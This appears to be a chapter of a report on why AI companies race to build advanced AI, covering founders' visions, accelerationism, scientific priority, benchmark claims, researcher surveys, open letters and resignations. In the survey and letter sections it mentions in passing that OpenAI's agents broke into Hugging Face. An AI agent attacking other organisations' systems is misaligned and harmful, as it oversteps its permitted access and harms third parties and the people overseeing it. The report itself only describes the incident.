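Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the fullest account of these hopes by the head of a frontier developer. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

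Amodei bases his case for medicine on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that biology is short of talent, which AI could supply. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts progress could go much faster, because cells take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others finish.

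On this basis he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and thinks it could cut cancer by 95% or more and double the human lifespan. He is less confident about poverty, and calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy. He also admits that his list of medical advances rests on no rigorous method. He sounded surer in August 2026, when he wrote on X that most human disease could be cured in about five to ten years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*.

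Amodei has a personal reason to weigh the harm that delay can do. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness, and within a few years researchers had found a treatment that saved most patients. He has said it angers him when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down.

Other leaders have made similar promises more briefly. Hassabis used to describe DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Altman predicted in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He treated this vision as a reason to build data centres, warning that without far more computing power and energy, AI would be so scarce that it would mostly serve the rich and countries would fight over it.

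These companies' spending on less profitable benefits is better evidence of their beliefs than their leaders' statements. DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures for free. Anthropic runs its own biology laboratory, although Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that the company had not yet found a way to make this research profitable. But he also thinks a drug company might pay hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to make one drug 2% better, and that a cure would win the public's trust. The laboratory is therefore also a reasonable investment for a company that wants only money.

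### AI as successor or partner

Some people count the AI itself as part of the good that AI will bring. Musk has said that Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that he expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them.

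Page has said almost nothing about this in public, and both witnesses worried about AI far more than he did, so they may have made his view sound more extreme than it was. Altman has preferred that humans join with AI rather than be replaced by it. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that a merger was probably the best case, because two separate species that wanted the same things would come into conflict.

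Someone who sees AI as humanity's rightful heir has less to fear from losing control of it, and so less reason to slow down for safety.

### Acceleration as a duty

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start under a pseudonym in 2022. Its founders claimed that the universe tends towards intelligent systems that use ever more energy, and that people should help this along. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. On this view, slowing AI is wrong even if the delay causes no deaths.

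Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in several AI companies, gave a more practical argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. According to TechRadar, he also thought AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He concluded that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that letting people die by preventing useful AI was "a form of murder".

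Calling delay murder assumes that failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, which few people believe. But even without that word, haste looks like a moral duty if each year of delay means deaths that a faster developer would have prevented.

Fortune (2023) made two objections, asking whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. The first is a good question, since a government could slow the race to AGI while leaving narrow tools such as AlphaFold alone. But in his essay, Amodei expects the great acceleration to come from AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing and running experiments, rather than from tools that only analyse data. If he is right, slowing general AI would delay most of the cures too. How much the second objection matters depends on how great the danger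 is.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. A developer can bring it forward by one year by hurrying, but this adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive. Hurrying would then cause 8 million expected deaths and prevent 20 million, so the developer should hurry.

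If the disaster would also prevent 100 billion future people from ever living, and each of them counts as much as a person alive today, the expected loss rises to 108 million lives, and the expected harm of hurrying far exceeds the benefit. The two are equal when a future life counts for 12% as much as a present one.

| Weight of a future life compared with a present one | Largest added risk worth taking to arrive a year earlier |
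|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 100% | 1 in 5,400 |

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that someone who counts all possible future people equally should accept a delay in technology of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He argued that someone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry, because most of them will die before the technology arrives if it is developed slowly.

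The view that Tegmark attributes to Page changes the calculation again. If AI successors with lives as valuable as ours replaced humanity, the disaster would still kill 8 billion people, but not all of the 100 billion future lives would be lost. Someone who believes this can care a great deal about the distant future and still want to build advanced AI quickly.

The example also assumes that an extra year improves safety very little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If a year of safety research cut a 10% risk by a twentieth, to 9.5%, waiting would save 40 million lives in expectation and lose 20 million, even without counting future people. Anyone who accepts Amodei's estimate and thinks safety research works at all has a strong case for delay, whatever they believe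 about cures.

In 2024, Amodei drew a different lesson from Andreessen's. He thought market forces would bring AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas people could do a lot to change the risks, and he gave this as a reason for Anthropic to talk mostly about risks. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down. That month, Altman called even a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*.

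### Missions in company documents

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI added that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. Taken literally, this describes a company that believes in AGI's benefits but does not need to win the race to build it.

In its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, the OpenAI non-profit described its aim as AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2024 return omitted "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and used wording close to the charter's.

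Anthropic's purpose has changed less. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic now describes the goal as "the long-term benefit of humanity" and calls this the "Company Purpose", a term that the Los Angeles Times counted 42 times in 318 pages. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it cannot promise to achieve this purpose.

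Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, whom it interviewed, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The article adds that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

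Anthropic has changed how it uses its vision more than how it words its purpose. In 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic talked little about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that talk about them a lot can sound like propagandists. He also thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own business. In November 2026 Anthropic's web page for investors opened with a passage from the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. The same page reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. By then the letter was also helping to sell shares, though the founders may believe every word of it.

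### Critics of the visions

The best-known critique is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the pursuit of AGI. They say developers use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability for the harm their systems do now. They would prefer narrow systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test properly.

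The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), sees a mission like OpenAI's as a way to attract talent and capital and to sweep aside regulation and dissent. She adds that the mission is vague enough for the company's leaders to reinterpret whenever they need to.

Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of harms from AI, makes a narrower complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He objects that Anthropic describes the risks AI poses to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else, and he wants it to publish a second document covering that harm. Some people who fear extinction are as suspicious as Hao. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises the case of one critic, who concludes that Anthropic's real mission is to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons.

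Critics of Gebru and Torres most often reply that they lump together people who disagree about the main question. Bostrom is a leading figure in several of the movements they name, and his argument favours long delays if future people count, while Andreessen listed the idea of existential risk among the enemies of progress. The reply is fair about speed, but it does not answer the charge about accountability.

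A founder can use a mission in the ways Hao describes and still believe in it. Amodei shares some of the critics' unease. He dislikes AI leaders talking about the future as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thinks it is dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms. The critics are most persuasive when a company answers a complaint about present harm by pointing to future cures, because nobody can check the cures yet, while Chakravorti's register already has 103 entries.

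### What a profit tax does to a believer

A profit tax can make it cheaper for a believer to hurry. Suppose that spending another $10 billion would bring AGI forward by a month, and that the head of a profitable company would give up $9 billion of profit for that month. Without a tax, he would not spend the money. With a 21% tax and full deductions, the $10 billion costs the company only $7.9 billion, so he spends it.

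The tax reaches some of the benefit a believer hopes for. If a company sells a cure, its earnings are part of the money prize and are taxed. But patients usually gain far more from a cure than they pay for it, and the tax doesn't reduce the value a believer places on that gain.

The exception is someone who wants profits to spend on the mission. If he hopes to win $60 billion and use it all to vaccinate people in poor countries, a 50% tax leaves him $30 billion and half the vaccinations. Because he is seeking money, even for an unselfish aim, the tax slows him as it would anyone else who could not deduct all his costs. He would mind the tax less if he thought the government would spend its half well.

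The exception matters mainly for money that leaves the company, because a company that puts its profits back into research can deduct most of the cost. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, in addition to its founders' own pledges. A tax that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake by up to $20 billion.

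## Scientific prestige and being first

Many people who build advanced AI trained as scientists, and in science most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. AI companies compete for similar credit when they announce that their model is the first to win a medal, prove a theorem or top a ranking.

### The priority rule

Scientists call credit for being first "priority". Under the priority rule, as *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defines it, the first person to make a discovery gains at the expense of everyone else working towards it, however close they came.

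*Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why scientists care about being first. Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone can use it, and the only property he keeps is other people's recognition that the result was his. Merton attributed the long history of quarrels over priority to this rather than to vanity, since modest scientists fought too, and friends with nothing to gain often fought for them.

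Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, explain the priority rule as a way of rewarding work that outsiders cannot easily monitor. A university cannot tell whether a mathematician who proved nothing this year was lazy or unlucky, but it can see who published a proof first. The rule also makes scientists share what they find, since they have to publish to claim the credit. Dasgupta and David think this is the main difference between science and technology, because people who develop technology profit by owning their work or keeping it secret. They also see a drawback in that the rule makes scientists care a great deal about who makes a discovery, when only its timing matters to society.

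Laboratories can race for scientific credit even when no money is at stake. In the contest model, effort depends on the difference between what the winner and the loser get. If the winner gets 100 units of credit and the loser none, two equal laboratories each put in effort worth 25 units. If the loser gets 80 instead, the difference is only 20 and each puts in 5. If both get the same credit, neither has a reason to hurry.

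### What the runner-up loses

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the rewards for being first in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require a team to deposit its structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which hides it from competitors until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams deposited the same structure before any of them could see the others' work. These races involved about 5% of all projects.

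Because both teams had already finished, the later differences between them mostly reflect the value of being first. Hill and Stein found the results of the races very hard to predict, which suggests that the winners were not simply better scientists. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Scientists on losing teams were also about 6% less likely to be depositing structures five years later, and their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer if they were new to the field.

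Despite this penalty, the losing paper still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed thought a losing paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper at 27%, when it was about 3%. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). In the contest model, a 21% penalty would lead each laboratory to put in effort worth about 5, and a 59% penalty about 15, so scientists who misjudge the penalty this badly would race nearly three times as hard as the rewards justify.

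Reputation also affects how citations are split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%, less than its rival. An unknown AI developer that reaches a result first may likewise get less credit than a famous competitor it beat.

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined how competition affects the research. They used what researchers knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. The most promising structures were 60% more likely than the least promising to be the subject of a race. Teams completed them more than two months sooner, but the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

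To check whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of structures and who publish only about a fifth of their results in journals. Among these groups, quality fell less as a structure's importance rose. In a separate survey experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they thought they had many competitors.

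Later teams repeated many of the rushed experiments and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. AI developers probably also check their work less when rivals seem close, but later teams may not be able to repair the damage, because a badly tested model could do serious harm before anyone can redo the work.

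### What scientists give up in pay

If scientists value credit, some should accept lower pay for the chance to earn it. Firms that restrict publishing pay more, according to earlier research cited in Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*. A simple comparison of salaries can mislead, because firms that let scientists publish may also hire better ones, who could earn more anywhere. Comparing several offers made to the same person avoids this problem. Among postdoctoral biologists with more than one job offer, jobs with more scientific freedom paid less.

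Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in how much they allowed their staff to publish. Some wanted a great deal more money to give up publishing, and the abler scientists asked for more. Others seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach report a later survey of over 1,900 people finishing doctorates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, while more than a third would do so for no extra pay.

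A secretive firm can avoid paying much extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it may have to settle for weaker researchers.

These estimates are a poor guide to what AI researchers would give up. They come mostly from students answering questions about ordinary salaries. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who would give up $20,000 a year to publish might not give up $2 million. But a researcher who already has several million dollars may care more about his standing than about another million.

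Sauermann and Roach point out that some scientists publish to improve their later pay, and for them a large enough salary is a good substitute for publishing. It is a much worse substitute for scientists who publish because they want science to advance.

Some AI researchers have given up a lot of money. OpenAI paid Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016, and he told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers several times larger. OpenAI was then a non-profit that published much of its work, so his choice could equally reflect a wish for scientific credit or belief in the mission.

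A researcher may also join a secretive developer for the sake of science. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about the rewards of academic science than those who wanted university careers, and more about salary and access to resources. In AI the scarce resource is computing power. A university scientist usually cannot find out what happens when somebody trains a model ten times larger, but an employee of a frontier developer can.

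### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students, and AI developers use its problems to test their models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of a gold medal. At the July 2025 contest, gold required 35 points out of 42.

On 19 July, hours after the closing ceremony, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to mark the answers. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini Deep Think model had also scored 35, and that the Olympiad's own markers had confirmed the result.

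Hassabis complained about the timing, writing on X that the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had checked their results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved, and that DeepMind had done so. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had told an organiser its plans, had agreed to wait until after the closing ceremony, and had not been asked to wait longer. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's entry, added that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking scheme. OpenAI had scored 35, so losing one point would have meant silver.

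OpenAI's two-day lead made no difference to anybody's sales. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this much mathematical ability for many months, though Google began selling subscribers a faster, weaker version of its model within two weeks. OpenAI's hurry is therefore fairly good evidence that it wanted to be first for the sake of being first. DeepMind's complaint is evidence of the same wish, because a company that did not mind coming second would have had little reason to explain why it did.

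But credit of this kind is also useful in business. A gold medal helps a company recruit mathematicians and impresses investors, who rarely read proofs. OpenAI announced its result first by choosing its own graders, much as the biologists Hill and Stein studied saved time by checking their work less.

### Theorems and benchmark scores

AI companies have since competed regularly to be first in mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in other people's published papers. Weil deleted the post, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Finding forgotten papers is valuable to mathematicians, but it doesn't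 earn credit for solving the problems first.

OpenAI went much further in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind a claim OpenAI had made a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that the computer program Lean can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

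A company that wanted credit for being first in many fields at once would publish in this way, before mathematicians had time to check everything. It might also do so to help mathematicians, who can't use unpublished manuscripts. Money explains the choice of subject less well. Hardly anybody pays for theorems, and even the $1 million that a mathematical foundation offers for solving the main Navier–Stokes problem is trivial to OpenAI. The best commercial explanation is advertising, which would matter to a company preparing to sell shares.

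Competing for high benchmark scores is weaker evidence of a desire for prestige, because customers use the scores to choose products. But it shows how far companies will go to appear to be first. In April 2025, Meta came second on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked 32nd. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before launching Llama 4.

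OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the puzzles and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models from different developers. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test.

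### "Too sweet"

The best-known statement of the scientist's motive in AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, Hinton says he expects governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asks why he does the research, Hinton replies that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

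The remark is credible because people who make up a motive usually choose a more admirable one. It also shows that a scientist can foresee harm and still continue the work.

Hinton was talking about the pleasure of discovery rather than credit for it, and the two motives lead to somewhat different behaviour. Someone who wants credit has to be first and be seen to be first. A curious person doesn't need to be first, but can still feel hurried, because a rival might publish the solution to a puzzle before they solve it. If the rival keeps the method secret, others can still work it out for themselves. Curiosity might also be satisfied by slower work, such as finding out how existing models function. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

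One scientist's remark is a small sample, and what AI researchers say in surveys is a better guide to how common the motive is.

### Secrecy as a test

Scientists have to publish to claim priority, so a company that raced mainly for scientific credit would have reason to publish its methods. Frontier developers used to publish theirs. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in enough detail for anyone to copy it, and OpenAI used it in its own models. By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before releasing generative AI papers it considered strategic. A former DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish kills a researcher's career.

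The race did not slow down as the companies published less. This is evidence that scientific credit is not their main reason for racing, although individual researchers may still want it.

The test is imperfect, because people who race for credit also keep secrets. About 80% of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication. They were hiding unfinished work from competitors and would publish once they had won. But frontier developers keep their methods secret even after a model is on sale, which a wish for scientific credit doesn't explain.

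A company can also claim a first without explaining how it was done. In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, so that he could later prove he had known it without revealing it at the time. Similarly, at the Olympiad, OpenAI published its model's proofs but not the method that produced them. Mathematicians could check the answers, so OpenAI got much of the credit and kept its advantage. Dasgupta and David's bargain, in which society gives credit in return for knowledge, works badly here because the public learns only that such a result is possible.

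Standing among insiders may be enough for the researchers themselves. They probably care most about the opinions of a few hundred people at rival companies, who learn who did what from conversation and from colleagues who change jobs. A rival's enormous offer to a researcher with few recent papers suggests that the rival knows what he has done. But the prospect of such an offer is also a financial reason to do the work, which weakens the test.

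Companies do publish when public credit is the main reward. DeepMind described its protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2 in full in 2021, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Among frontier developers, DeepSeek has kept closest to the scientific tradition by publishing both its models and much of its method. Its founder, Liang, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that openness was more cultural than commercial, and that it brought honour and attracted talented people. But a company that starts behind has less to lose by being open, and may gain users and free improvements.

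Secrecy may make the race faster. In Hill and Stein's model, researchers cannot see one another's progress, so nobody can visibly pull ahead and nobody has a reason to relax. AI developers are in the same position between releases. Prestige probably explains much of why researchers work so hard and want to be at a leading developer, but less of why the companies spend so much.

### What a profit tax does to prestige

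A profit tax cannot take a share of scientific prestige, such as the reputation that comes with a Nobel Prize. If a developer can deduct its costs, the tax also reduces what it pays, after tax, to pursue that prestige.

But competing for prestige in AI is expensive. A mathematician who wants to be first to a result needs little more than a salary and time, whereas an AI developer needs computing power. If outside investors pay for it, they care about their return, so a tax on that return can limit spending on prestige.

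In the earlier example of two equal developers, each has a money prize of 60. If the other 40 is all prestige, each wants to spend 25 without a tax. Its investors have an even chance of winning 60, so they will provide up to 30 if they only need to break even. Under a 50% tax with no deductions, the developer still wants to spend 17.5, partly for the prestige, but its investors now expect only 15 and will provide no more than that.

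Deductions raise the limit on what investors will fund, because the tax saving pays part of each dollar spent. If the developer can deduct 60% of its costs, it wants to spend 25, the same as without the tax. But its investors do not value its prestige and will now fund only about 21, so the tax slows it. If it can deduct everything, the limit is 30, and it will still spend more than it would without the tax. Alphabet is close to this case, and DeepMind does not have to persuade new investors that a medal is worth the money.

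Prestige also depends on rank, so slowing all developers equally would not reduce anyone's prestige. If they all had a tenth less computing power, the same one would probably still be first, only later. A tax on computing power would come closer to slowing them equally than a profit tax would.

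## What staff say in surveys, open letters and resignations

The thousands of employees who build AI may have different motives from the founders who set their companies' direction. There seems to be no published survey of why frontier developers' staff work there or whether they would slow down if they could. It would be useful to ask engineers whether they would stop building models for two years on full pay. Anyone who said no would have a reason to hurry other than salary, though that reason might be the value of their shares.

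The evidence that does exist comes from surveys of AI researchers in general, open letters, and people who resigned and gave their reasons.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey began in 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its latest round. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% answered, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The results came out in September 2026.

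One question asked what worldwide pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Faster progress got 34%, slower progress 34% and the current pace 29%. Support for faster and slower progress had also been about equal in 2023, at roughly 35% each, but The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* reports that 15.6% then wanted progress to be much faster, three times as many as wanted it much slower. By the end of 2024, the share wanting it much slower had risen from 5% to 9%.

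These answers show less about racing than they seem to, because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally. A researcher who chose "slower" might still want their own company to work as fast as possible if its rivals did.

Many of the same researchers were worried. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. About 51% put it at 10% or more. Since only 34% of respondents wanted slower progress, at least a third of that worried group presumably didn't want it. They may expect benefits that outweigh the danger, or doubt that going slower would reduce it. The wording of the risk question seems to matter little. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey used four versions, of which three had a median of 5% and one had a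 median of 10%.

The survey is a poor guide to what staff at frontier developers think. AI Impacts believes these staff are under-represented, because their employers now publish much less at the conferences it used to compile its list of people to survey, and Portfolio gives no separate figures for them. The answers also date from 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A newer poll, run by the technology news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both figures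 can be right if more than a tenth wanted to stop altogether. But even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the questions differed from those AI Impacts asked, so the poll is not good evidence that opinion has changed since 2024.

A few surveys have included developers' staff, but none reveals their motives. *New Survey*, by the research institute GovAI, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023 whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. The 51 who replied largely agreed, and company staff agreed slightly more than the others on average. That is encouraging, but agreeing that a company should test its models doesn't commit staff to anything. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys experts every month, some of them from frontier companies, but asks what they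 expect AI to do rather than what they want. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 272 specialists in AI risk, only nine of whom worked for a frontier company.

### The 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

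The staff's open letter asked for the means to slow AI down later, so people who thought the current pace acceptable could sign it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is one reason so many did. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated the request by reporting that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

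Signers disagreed widely in their comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

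The letter had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing from the list. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate of the share of staff who signed, based on headcounts from the networking site LinkedIn and signatures counted slightly later.

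| Developer | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, since some of the Google signers work in other parts of the company. But the headcounts include sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher at all three than the figures in the table. Senior people were especially likely to sign, and the signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

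The 96% who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or not seen the letter on its first day, so the list of signatures does not show what most employees wanted.

Signing was also easy for most of those who did. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within a day, and Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive. Signing may have taken more nerve at Meta, which declined to comment, and at Google, which did not immediately respond. That could explain some of the difference in the table, as could Anthropic's recruitment of people who worry about AI. But 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. They could not have been hoping for admiration, so their signatures are slightly better evidence of sincere opinion.

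An employee who wanted only to get rich could have signed, because a joint slowdown would save every developer money. Someone who wanted to be first could have signed too. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's Olympiad score within hours of the closing ceremony in 2025, was one of the signatories.

### The 2024 letter

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from June 2024, had 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred staff from criticising them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes failed.

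The request about agreements arose because journalists had revealed in May that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI apologised and dropped the threat.

Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one to give his name while employed at a frontier developer. The 2024 letter criticised the signers' employers and asked them to give something up. The 2026 letter made its request to the government, the employers applauded it, and it had almost ninety times as many signers. Employees were certainly more alarmed by 2026, after a summer of hacking incidents, but saying so had also become much safer.

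### Resignations

Staff who resign normally give up more than staff who sign an open letter. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he did not know it would when he refused.

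Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. His move is good evidence that he cared how a company built AI, but it probably did little to slow the race, because it moved a skilled researcher from one developer to a competitor.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 without moving to another developer. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that many people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

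Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. New employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon would have reached six months in November, about when Anthropic's shares began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

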